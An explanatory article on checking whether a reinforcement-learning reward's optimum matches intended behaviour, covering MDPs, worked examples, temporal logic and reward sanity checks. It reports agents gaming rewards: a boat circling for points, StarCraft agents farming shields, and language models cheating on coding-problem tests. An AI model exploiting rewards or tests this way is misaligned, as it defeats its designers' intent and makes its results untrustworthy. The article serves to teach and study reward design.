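# Checking whether a reward function's optimum really is the intended behavior

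## Rewards, optimal policies and the ways they miss the intention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The reward is meant to represent what the designer wants, but an agent may earn a lot of it by doing something the designer never had in mind. Because training pushes the agent toward high reward, a designer can ask beforehand what behavior would maximize the reward and compare that with the intended behavior.

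### Definitions

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step before it.

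In symbols close to those of Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, an MDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ, d₀). S and A are the sets of states and actions, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) has the return

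G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and the expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G(τ) over the trajectories that π produces.

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, and follows π from then on. An optimal policy π∗ is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, count any maximizer of J as optimal. There may be several, and a learner may settle on any of them. The values of an optimal policy satisfy two equations:

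V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a)

Q∗(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′)], summed over s′

The best return from a state is the value of the best action there, and an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state. Training seldom reaches the exact maximum, so it also helps to define a near-optimal policy as one whose expected return is within a stated tolerance of that maximum.

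Designers rarely have the true reward, which would express exactly what they want, so they write or learn a proxy, usually from quantities that are easy to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the mistakes in such proxies into three types, with examples from traffic control. A proxy can give the right quantities the wrong weights, for instance by penalizing acceleration, and therefore carbon emissions, too little. It can substitute one quantity for another, such as average speed for commuting time. It can also measure too small an area, such as only the highways, and so push congestion onto local streets. Pan et al. trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. Five led to behavior with low true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a substituted quantity, and the only one with too small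 a scope. A proxy can therefore differ from the true reward without visible harm, so what matters is whether the policies that maximize it are acceptable.

### Three questions about a reward and an agent

An agent's behavior depends on three separate factors: whether the reward's optimum matches the intention, whether training reaches that optimum, and whether the trained policy behaves the same way in situations that did not occur in training.

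AI safety researchers draw part of this distinction under other names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates specification gaming, which comes from a flawed specification, from goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but fails in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that either can occur without the other, and cites an agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin in a video game. That reward was correct, but the agent could still learn the wrong goal from it. A policy can also fail through incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for this in a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese that usually lay in a corner. Some policies failed when the cheese was elsewhere, so the researchers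 scored them on reaching the corner and concluded that the mouse was capable but had the wrong goal.

The checks in the following sections concern whether the optimum matches the intention. A designer can examine this before training because π∗ is defined only by the parts of the MDP, not by the learning algorithm, neural network or number of training steps. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) aim to develop ways to evaluate a proposed reward regardless of which algorithm will later optimize it.

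### A cleaning robot

A reward's optimum can miss the intention even in a very small task. A robot starts in a dirty room, where it can only clean. Once the room is clean, it can stop or dump rubbish, which makes the room dirty again.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty room | Clean | +1 | Clean room |
| Clean room | Stop | 0 | Episode ends |
| Clean room | Dump rubbish | −c | Dirty room |

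The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the designer intends the robot to clean once and stop. Suppose first that dumping costs nothing, so c = 0. The intended policy collects a single reward of 1, and its return is 1. A robot that dumps rubbish whenever the room is clean collects 1 at the start, nothing on the next step, 1 on the step after, and so on without end. Its return is

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

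The loop of cleaning and dumping earns more than five times as much as the intended behavior.

Mixed policies do not make the intended behavior optimal either. If the robot dumps with probability p each time it finds the room clean, its expected return J satisfies J = 1 + 0.81pJ, which gives J = 1/(1 − 0.81p). This rises from 1 at p = 0 to 5.26 at p = 1, so the loop is the only optimal policy. In a clean room, stopping is worth 0 and dumping is worth 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74. The loop remains optimal for every discount factor γ above zero, because its return of 1/(1 − γ²) is always greater than the return of 1 from cleaning once and stopping. A large enough penalty c for dumping can change the result.

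The designer wanted a clean room but rewarded acts of cleaning. The same reward would work as intended if the agent had no way to dump rubbish, so checking whether its optimum is the intended behavior requires looking at the rest of the MDP too. People respond to such incentives as well. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) uses a similar example of sweeping up trash and repeats a story about the researcher Tom Griffiths and his young daughter. He praised her for sweeping the floor, and she tipped the trash back out to sweep it up again for more praise.

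It is easy to write a reward function whose optimum is not the intended behavior, because each value can look sensible alone. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. One participant ranked the states from best to worst: neither hungry nor thirsty (reward 1), only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both (−1). Under that reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent receives 0.3 for every hungry step there and risks thirst if it walks to the food. Most participants (83%) ranked states one at a time like this, and 53% submitted rewards whose optimal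 policy did not perform the task.

### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

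Google DeepMind (2020) later wrote that the points for targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. One policy that outscores the intended behavior is enough to prove that the intended behavior is not optimal, and OpenAI's boat scored higher by circling than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. This result does not establish that the boat's circle is the best possible policy.

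The loop also depended on the lagoon and the reappearing targets. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that designers have to analyze a reward together with its whole environment. It also includes a first-hand account of a StarCraft II case even closer to that of the cleaning robot. Agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, including their regenerating shields, and learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again.

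### Why watching a trained agent is a weak test

OpenAI discovered the problem by training an agent and looking at what it did. Most designers work this way. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and her coauthors, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Gleave and colleagues use the term "rollout method" for training a policy on the reward and then examining the trajectories (rollouts) it produces.

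The method takes a lot of computation. Booth's team could test 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps running estimates of the action values. With deep neural networks, one training run took 3 to 11 minutes even on a grid of 36 squares, and the team cut the number of rewards to 107. Robots and demanding physics simulators require far more computation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that running a half-trained policy in these settings can also be unsafe.

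A good reward can look bad when the learning algorithm fails to optimize it. One of the 107 rewards scored 232,055 with the deep-learning algorithm DDQN but only 107 with another, A2C, where the score counts steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes. The team had already established that this reward has the right optimum, at least in the easier layouts of the grid. A rerun with 30 agents per algorithm narrowed the gap to roughly 139,000 against 15,000. Someone who had tried only A2C would probably have rejected the reward. The learning rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal, yet changing only the learning rate in Q-learning produced two almost unrelated rankings of the 5,196 rewards (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 means identical order). Part of the disagreement reflects learning speed, since the score covers all of training, but a designer who watches agents learn also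 sees speed mixed with the quality of what they learn.

Comparing returns helps locate the fault when an agent behaves badly. If the agent's return is higher than the intended behavior's, as with the boat, the reward is wrong. If it is lower, training failed to find an optimal policy, and the reward's optimum remains unknown. Many published results do not allow this comparison. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers on autonomous driving whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and only three reported the return of the trained policies.

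Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a weak learner may never find the behavior that a bad reward favors. For example, a Q-learning agent in the cleaning task with c = 0 might start with all its estimates at zero, always pick the action with the highest estimate, and break ties in favor of stopping. The estimate for stopping stays at zero because stopping earns 0, and the estimate for dumping stays at zero because the agent never tries it. The agent therefore cleans once and stops in every episode. This would look perfect to an observer, but trying dumping just once would raise its estimate above zero and start the loop.

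Pan and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. In one of their traffic simulations, the proxy rewarded average speed, while the true aim was short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway normally. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. In four of the five cases where a proxy led to bad behavior, the change came suddenly as the networks grew, so the behavior of small networks gave little warning. Knox and his coauthors suspect that designers typically train longer on the final reward than they did during their trials, which would take training past the point where anyone had observed the agent's behavior.

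A strong modern model doesn't always find an exploit either, meaning a behavior that earns high reward without doing the intended task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less cheating than the researchers expected, and they suspected that the model family, Qwen 3, was the reason. In separate fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized cheating from one problem to another much more readily.

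A rising success rate can conceal a fault in the reward. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained on a learned reward that scores images. During training the robots succeeded more often, but in some cases they also acted on the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low, while handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored well. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object errors.

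Finally, rollouts test a reward only in the environment where they are run. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, for a user who prefers A to B and B to C. A learned reward that ranks them A, C, B sends the agent to A, so the rollout looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Retraining would help if the policy had merely generalized badly, but it would not help here, because C is now the optimum of the learned reward.

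## Stating the intended behaviour so that it can be checked

A designer can compare a reward's optimum with the intended behavior only after writing the intention down. For the agent that could reach the states A, B and C, the user's ranking was the standard for comparison. In general, a designer needs a specification, which is a statement of the intended behavior that anyone can check against a trajectory or a policy.

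### Rankings, sets and tests

One way to state the intended behaviour is to rank trajectories. For the cleaning robot, "clean, stop" belongs above "clean, dump, clean, stop". Comparisons like this take minutes to write, and a designer can use them to test a reward by hand. But they cover only the trajectories the designer thought of, and exploits are often missing from that list. A ranking also leaves out attitudes to risk. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would choose B for certain or a coin flip between A and C.

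An ordering of policies can express preferences about risk, because a policy determines how likely each trajectory is. But with |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state). A grid of 36 squares with four actions has about 4.7 × 10²¹ such policies, so a designer can rank only a few of them.

A set of acceptable policies is often shorter to write down. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues) describes such a set by listing the admissible actions in each state, ignoring states that the policy never visits. The list has at most |S| × |A| entries, but it leaves out how bad each failure is. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid with a goal and a fire. An agent that walks into the fire and an agent that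 never leaves the start both fail, but the list would not show that walking into the fire is worse.

For a program or a mathematical answer, the designer can write a reference solution and held-out tests, which are not used to compute the reward. The reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the tests accept a correct answer. Writing both may take longer than doing the task once. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried, or cause damage no test measures.

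### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing properties of whole trajectories. The designer chooses propositions that are true or false at each step and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and four operators about time. The table uses the definitions from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), with three propositions for the cleaning robot: clean, dump and stop. Each is true on the steps where the robot takes that action.

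| Operator | True when | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, □x | x holds now and at every later step | □¬dump | The robot never dumps rubbish |
| Eventually, ◇x | x holds now or at some later step | ◇stop | The robot stops at some point |
| Next, ○x | x holds at the next step | □(clean → ○stop) | The robot stops right after any cleaning |
| Until, x U y | y holds at some point, and x holds at every step before it | (¬dump) U stop | The robot stops without dumping first |

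LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, so the end of an episode becomes a final state that repeats forever. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) has a formula for a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The same pattern, with a ban on dumping, expresses the intention that the robot clean once and stop:

φ = [(¬clean) U (clean ∧ ○□¬clean)] ∧ □¬dump

The part in square brackets means that the robot cleans at some step and never again. In the original task this part would be enough, because dumping always leads to another cleaning. If the robot could also stand idle, it could clean once, dump the rubbish and leave the room dirty, which only □¬dump rules out.

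A formula can stay short no matter how many states there are. However, a trajectory either satisfies it or does not, with no degrees in between. The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot could idle for a year before cleaning and still satisfy φ. Like a reward, a formula can fail to capture what the designer intended. Suppose the designer wrote ◇□tidy, meaning that from some point on the room stays clean. A robot that dumps rubbish with probability 0.99 whenever the room is clean will eventually stop, so it satisfies this formula with probability 1.

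One policy can produce many trajectories, so *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) scores a policy by the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. A robot that dumps with probability p at each opportunity satisfies φ with probability 1 − p. The designer has to choose how high this probability must be. Where chance makes certainty impossible, a natural choice is the highest probability any policy can reach.

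The main drawback of LTL is the skill it takes. When Greenman and coauthors asked people to turn English sentences into formulas, 47% of the answers from a class of 57 students were wrong, as were 28% of those from 29 researchers who already knew LTL. The most common mistake was omitting "always". A designer who means □¬dump but writes ¬dump restricts only the first step. The robot can only clean on that step, so every policy satisfies the formula, including the endless loop.

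Reading formulas is hard too. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications in a related logic and asked whether each one guaranteed a win in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. When a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right, which is the worst kind of error for a reviewer.

Language models can write a first draft of a formal specification. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 real software requirements and concluded that they are becoming viable assistants for this work. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) used a harder benchmark of 1,475 formulas. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right, and accuracy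 fell as formulas grew. A draft that parses may still be wrong. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications in TLA+, another formal language. The models wrote valid specifications far more often than correct ones, and the strongest was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the interface names.

Newer models will probably do better, but the designer still has to confirm that a formula matches the intention. Bayat and coauthors translate each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to approve it. Siu's participants readily approved faulty specifications, so examples are a useful second check. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies trajectories that should satisfy each formula and others that should violate it. For the robot, "clean, stop" should pass and "clean, dump, clean,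 stop" should fail. The faulty formula ¬dump accepts both, so the second example reveals the mistake.

### Three pass criteria

Let OK be the set of policies that meet the specification and OPT(R) the set of optimal policies under the reward R. Let OPT_ε(R) be the set of near-optimal policies, those with J(π) ≥ J(π∗) − ε. A reward can then pass in three senses:

- Some optimal policy meets the specification: OPT(R) ∩ OK is not empty.
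- Every optimal policy meets it: OPT(R) ⊆ OK.
- Every near-optimal policy meets it: OPT_ε(R) ⊆ OK.

Each criterion implies the ones above it. The penalty c for dumping in the cleaning task shows how the criteria differ. Cleaning once and stopping returns 1 whatever c is, while the endless loop returns (1 − 0.9c)/0.19. The table uses ε = 0.05, and its last column covers only deterministic policies.

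| Penalty c | Return of the loop | Some optimal policy | Every optimal policy | Every near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.9 | 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.91 | 0.953 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 2 | −4.21 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Every optimal policy should have to meet the specification, not just one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so if only one had to meet the specification, this reward would pass for any intention that a policy can carry out. They count a robot's reward as aligned with a person's only if every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person.

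A designer needs at least this "every optimal policy" criterion, because an agent may learn any of the tied policies. Anyone who intends to train an agent should require the near-optimal version, with ε at least as large as the shortfall they expect from training. At c = 0.91, an agent that falls 0.05 short of the maximum could still dump rubbish forever.

If policies can be random, some near-optimal policy always breaks a strict ban on dumping, because a robot that dumps with a small enough probability loses only a tiny amount of return, however large the penalty. The designer can consider only deterministic policies, as Banihashem and coauthors do, or allow a small probability of failure. With c = 2 and ε = 0.05, every near-optimal policy dumps on fewer than 5% of its opportunities.

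### Whether any reward could pass

Before looking for a better reward, a designer may want to know whether one exists. Rewards are usually Markov, meaning they depend only on the current step. With such a reward, a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. So if no policy of this kind meets the specification, every Markov reward fails the "every optimal policy" criterion.

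If such a policy exists, some Markov reward passes. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent acts as that policy would and 0 otherwise. Any departure in a state the agent reaches lowers the return, so every optimal policy behaves the same way as that policy. Multiplying the reward by a large enough constant makes the gap in return between this behavior and all other deterministic behavior exceed any chosen ε. This settles whether a reward exists but gives little practical help, because the designer must already know a good policy.

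The petrol-station task has no such policy. At each step the car either stays where it is or drives to the station and back. Without memory, it either never goes or goes repeatedly, so it can't be guaranteed to go exactly once. Rewards that depend on history can express this task.

Abel and coauthors consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For the first type, the reward must make every acceptable deterministic policy optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

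A corridor shows why. Suppose the designer accepts "always left" and "always right" but no policy that changes direction, and suppose some reward makes both optimal from every state s. "Always left" takes the action left in s and earns V∗(s), and "always right" earns the same with the action right. Therefore

V∗(s) = Q∗(s, left) = Q∗(s, right)

and the two actions tie in every state. Now take any policy that mixes them. Whichever action it picks, the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V∗ of the next state equals V∗(s). Applying this step n times shows that the expected reward from n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V∗ of the state the agent has reached, still equals V∗(s). The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the mixed policy also earns V∗(s). Policies that turn back and forth are optimal too, and no Markov reward can exclude them.

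The condition "from every state" matters. If it covered only the start state, the designer could put the start in the middle and reward every move away from it, including pushes against the end walls. An agent that set off to the left would then lose reward by turning around.

Abel's team also considers a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks but not all. Suppose two states alternate whatever the agent does, and the agent should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. Write V(x, y) for the value of taking x in the first state and y in the second. The rewards from the two states simply add up, so

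V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

and the two acceptable policies on the left cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones on the right.

Abel and coauthors also give a method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It works because expected return is linear in the rewards:

J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a), summed over s and a

Here ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. For a set of acceptable policies, the method has four steps:

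1. Compute ρ_π for every acceptable policy and for its neighbors, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same J.
3. Require every neighbor to have a J lower by at least a margin δ.
4. Use linear programming to choose rewards, within fixed bounds, that make δ as large as possible. If δ is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

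Checking the neighbors is enough because a series of improvements, each in one state, leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and this series must pass through a neighbor before entering the acceptable set. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the environment and the specification, but a specification that lists policies can be exponentially long in the number of states.

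The researchers ran this method on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who will accept any one good policy can ignore most of these failures. The failures matter more to someone who wants the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, for example because training will stop early.

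*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a result from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that gives the exact condition under which a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies. The preference must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (the standard rules for consistent choice among gambles) and a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, this fifth axiom means that putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them by the factor γ but may not otherwise change it. The task with two alternating states violates this axiom because the better action in one state depends on the action just taken in the other.

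Other kinds of objective avoid particular limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives and finds none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimize. LTL and reward machines (rewards with a finite memory) can each express some tasks that the other cannot.

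### Changing an existing reward as little as possible

Often a designer already has a reward and wants to rule out certain actions without rewriting it. Banihashem and coauthors call this problem admissible policy teaching and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2022. Given an original reward R and a set of admissible policies, they look for a new reward R̂ that minimizes

‖R̂ − R‖ − λ(1 − γ) J_R(π)

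where ‖R̂ − R‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes, J_R(π) is the agent's return under the original reward, and λ sets how much that return matters. Every deterministic policy within ε of the optimum under R̂ must be admissible, and π is the worst of these for the designer.

For the cleaning robot with c = 0 and λ = 0, the obvious repair is a penalty of just over 0.9 for dumping, which is a change of size 0.9. A change of size 0.66 also makes the loop slightly worse than stopping. It lowers the reward for cleaning from 1 to about 0.56, raises the reward for stopping to 0.09 and sets the reward for dumping to −0.49.

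In larger tasks the smallest change is hard to find. Banihashem's team proves that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a change within a factor of √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)) of the smallest, for any constant p between 0 and 1. The proof in the full version, *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), builds MDPs from the classic problem of choosing triples so that every element appears exactly once. The difficulty comes from the exponentially many policies that an admissible set can contain. If the agent's actions do not affect the next state, the designer can treat each state separately and solve the problem efficiently.

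For other cases, the team wrote a local search that starts from the admissible policy with the highest original return, forbids one of that policy's actions at a time, and keeps any replacement that improves the objective. In a gridworld with a cliff, the resulting reward led the agent to the goal by a longer route away from the edge. A simpler greedy method produced a reward under which the agent moved back and forth between the start and the square below it. These moves were all admissible, but the agent never reached the goal. A designer who specifies only forbidden actions should therefore also specify what the agent has to achieve, such as ◇goal.

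## Testing a reward by hand on known trajectories

The easiest way to test a reward is to write down a few trajectories, calculate the return of each, and check whether ranking them by return gives the order a person would choose. This needs no training and often no simulator. For the cleaning robot, "clean, stop" returns 1 and "clean, dump, clean, stop" returns 1 − 0.9c + 0.81, where c is the penalty for dumping. The longer trajectory has the higher return whenever c is below 0.9, so comparing these two trajectories is enough to find the fault when c = 0.

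If a bad trajectory outscores the intended one, as with the boat, and the agent can always produce it, the reward's optimum is wrong. If the reward misranks two bad trajectories, it has a fault, but its optimum may still be right. For example, a driving reward that ranks a crash above staying parked does no harm as long as the car can always arrive safely and arriving has the highest return, but the fault matters once safe arrival is uncertain.

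### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues combined this comparison with seven other checks. They treat failing any of the first four checks as proof of a problem with the reward, and failing any of the last four as a warning.

| Check | A reward fails if | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It includes hints about how to behave, and nobody has shown that they are harmless | Fault |
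| Preference order | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other has the higher return | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble raises the expected return at odds that people would refuse | Fault |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that increases their return | Fault |
| Missing attributes | It leaves out an outcome that people care about | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two of its terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
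| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned it to improve how agents learn | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or what ends an episode | Warning |

Shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent toward good behavior. Some shaping methods provably leave the optimal policies unchanged. A reward passes the first check if its designers use one of these methods or give another convincing argument that their shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Failing this check is weaker evidence of a flawed reward than ranking trajectories wrongly, because shaping can be harmless even if no one has proved it.

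Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives an example of a harmful hint. An agent should reach a goal square as quickly as possible, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal. Without discounting, an agent that starts four squares away gets a return of 4 by walking straight there, 5 if it first takes a step back, and more the longer it goes back and forth. A reward of −1 per step until the goal avoids this problem. The return is then the negative of the time taken, and Knox advises designers to consider returns that are this easy to interpret.

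The loophole check needs a trained agent but uses the same calculation. The designer takes a trajectory with the bad habit, edits it as little as possible to remove the habit, and compares the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the habit.

The warnings show where a fault is likely. A driving function that rewards progress but omits passenger comfort does not penalize harsh braking. One with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Either mistake may leave the optimum unchanged, so the designer still has to find a trajectory on which it matters.

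### What the checks found in driving research

Knox's team applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. Thirteen used shaping, and two more arguably did. Some reward functions gave the car a bonus for staying near the center of its lane, and one penalized lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver.

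The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail, usually by writing to their authors. Eight used shaping, but none of these separated the shaping hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

For nine of these papers, the team could estimate the returns of two simple trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. Such a reward is easy to write by accident. In an example from Knox, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so the crash returns 3 while staying parked returns 0.

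### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can put a crash below staying parked and still favor reckless driving. Any car that sets off might crash, so the designer also needs to know what chance of a crash makes driving no better than staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. The indifference point is the value of p that solves

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

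Suppose success returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −10. Then 0 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p = 0.5, and the reward favors driving whenever more than half the trips succeed. A designer can also choose the acceptable risk first and solve for the crash return:

| Crashes accepted | p | Return a crash must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 trips | 0.5 | −10 |
| 1 in 100 trips | 0.99 | −990 |
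| 1 in 100,000 trips | 0.99999 | −999,990 |

To accept only one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer has to set the crash penalty at about 1,000,000, which is 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip. Few people would choose such a large penalty by intuition. Training code can also undo its effect, because some programs clip every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a success and a crash count equally again.

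Knox's team converted each indifference point p, the probability of finishing a trip, into a distance per crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, the car travels an average of p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trip lengths per crash. With p = 0.5 and trips of 10 km, that is one crash every 15 km. Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards would favor driving with 2,000 times as many crashes as the team roughly estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

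One of the two rewards that ranked the parked car correctly was for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for crossing, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. With a time limit of 20 seconds, a car that never moves loses 1. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty for time spent driving, the indifference point is 9/11, so driving scores higher than waiting if more than about 82% of crossings succeed. Where obstacles block the view, the limit is 60 seconds, a car that never moves loses 3, and the indifference point drops to 7/11, or about 64%. Driving can therefore outscore waiting at a higher crash rate where the driver can see less.

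One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an agent that cannot yet drive will crash often, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and his coauthors reply that the true reward should still express the risk people accept, and that designers can deal with the difficulty of learning separately. They can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its full value during training.

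Gambles can expose other faults. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then has the same expected return as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but Knox's team would much rather use the one that cancels.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Comparing trajectories one pair at a time shows where a reward is wrong but gives no overall measure of agreement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return. It is a rank correlation known as Kendall's tau-b:

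σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

For example, suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

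The calculation needs only a person's preferences, not a true reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policies, doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water grid that Booth's team had used. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. Their average workload rating on a seven-point scale was 3.19 without the coefficient, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with the plot added. The ranking came from the same measure of success that the researchers used to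 judge the trained agents, so the study shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking is right, but not that a real expert's ranking would be good enough.

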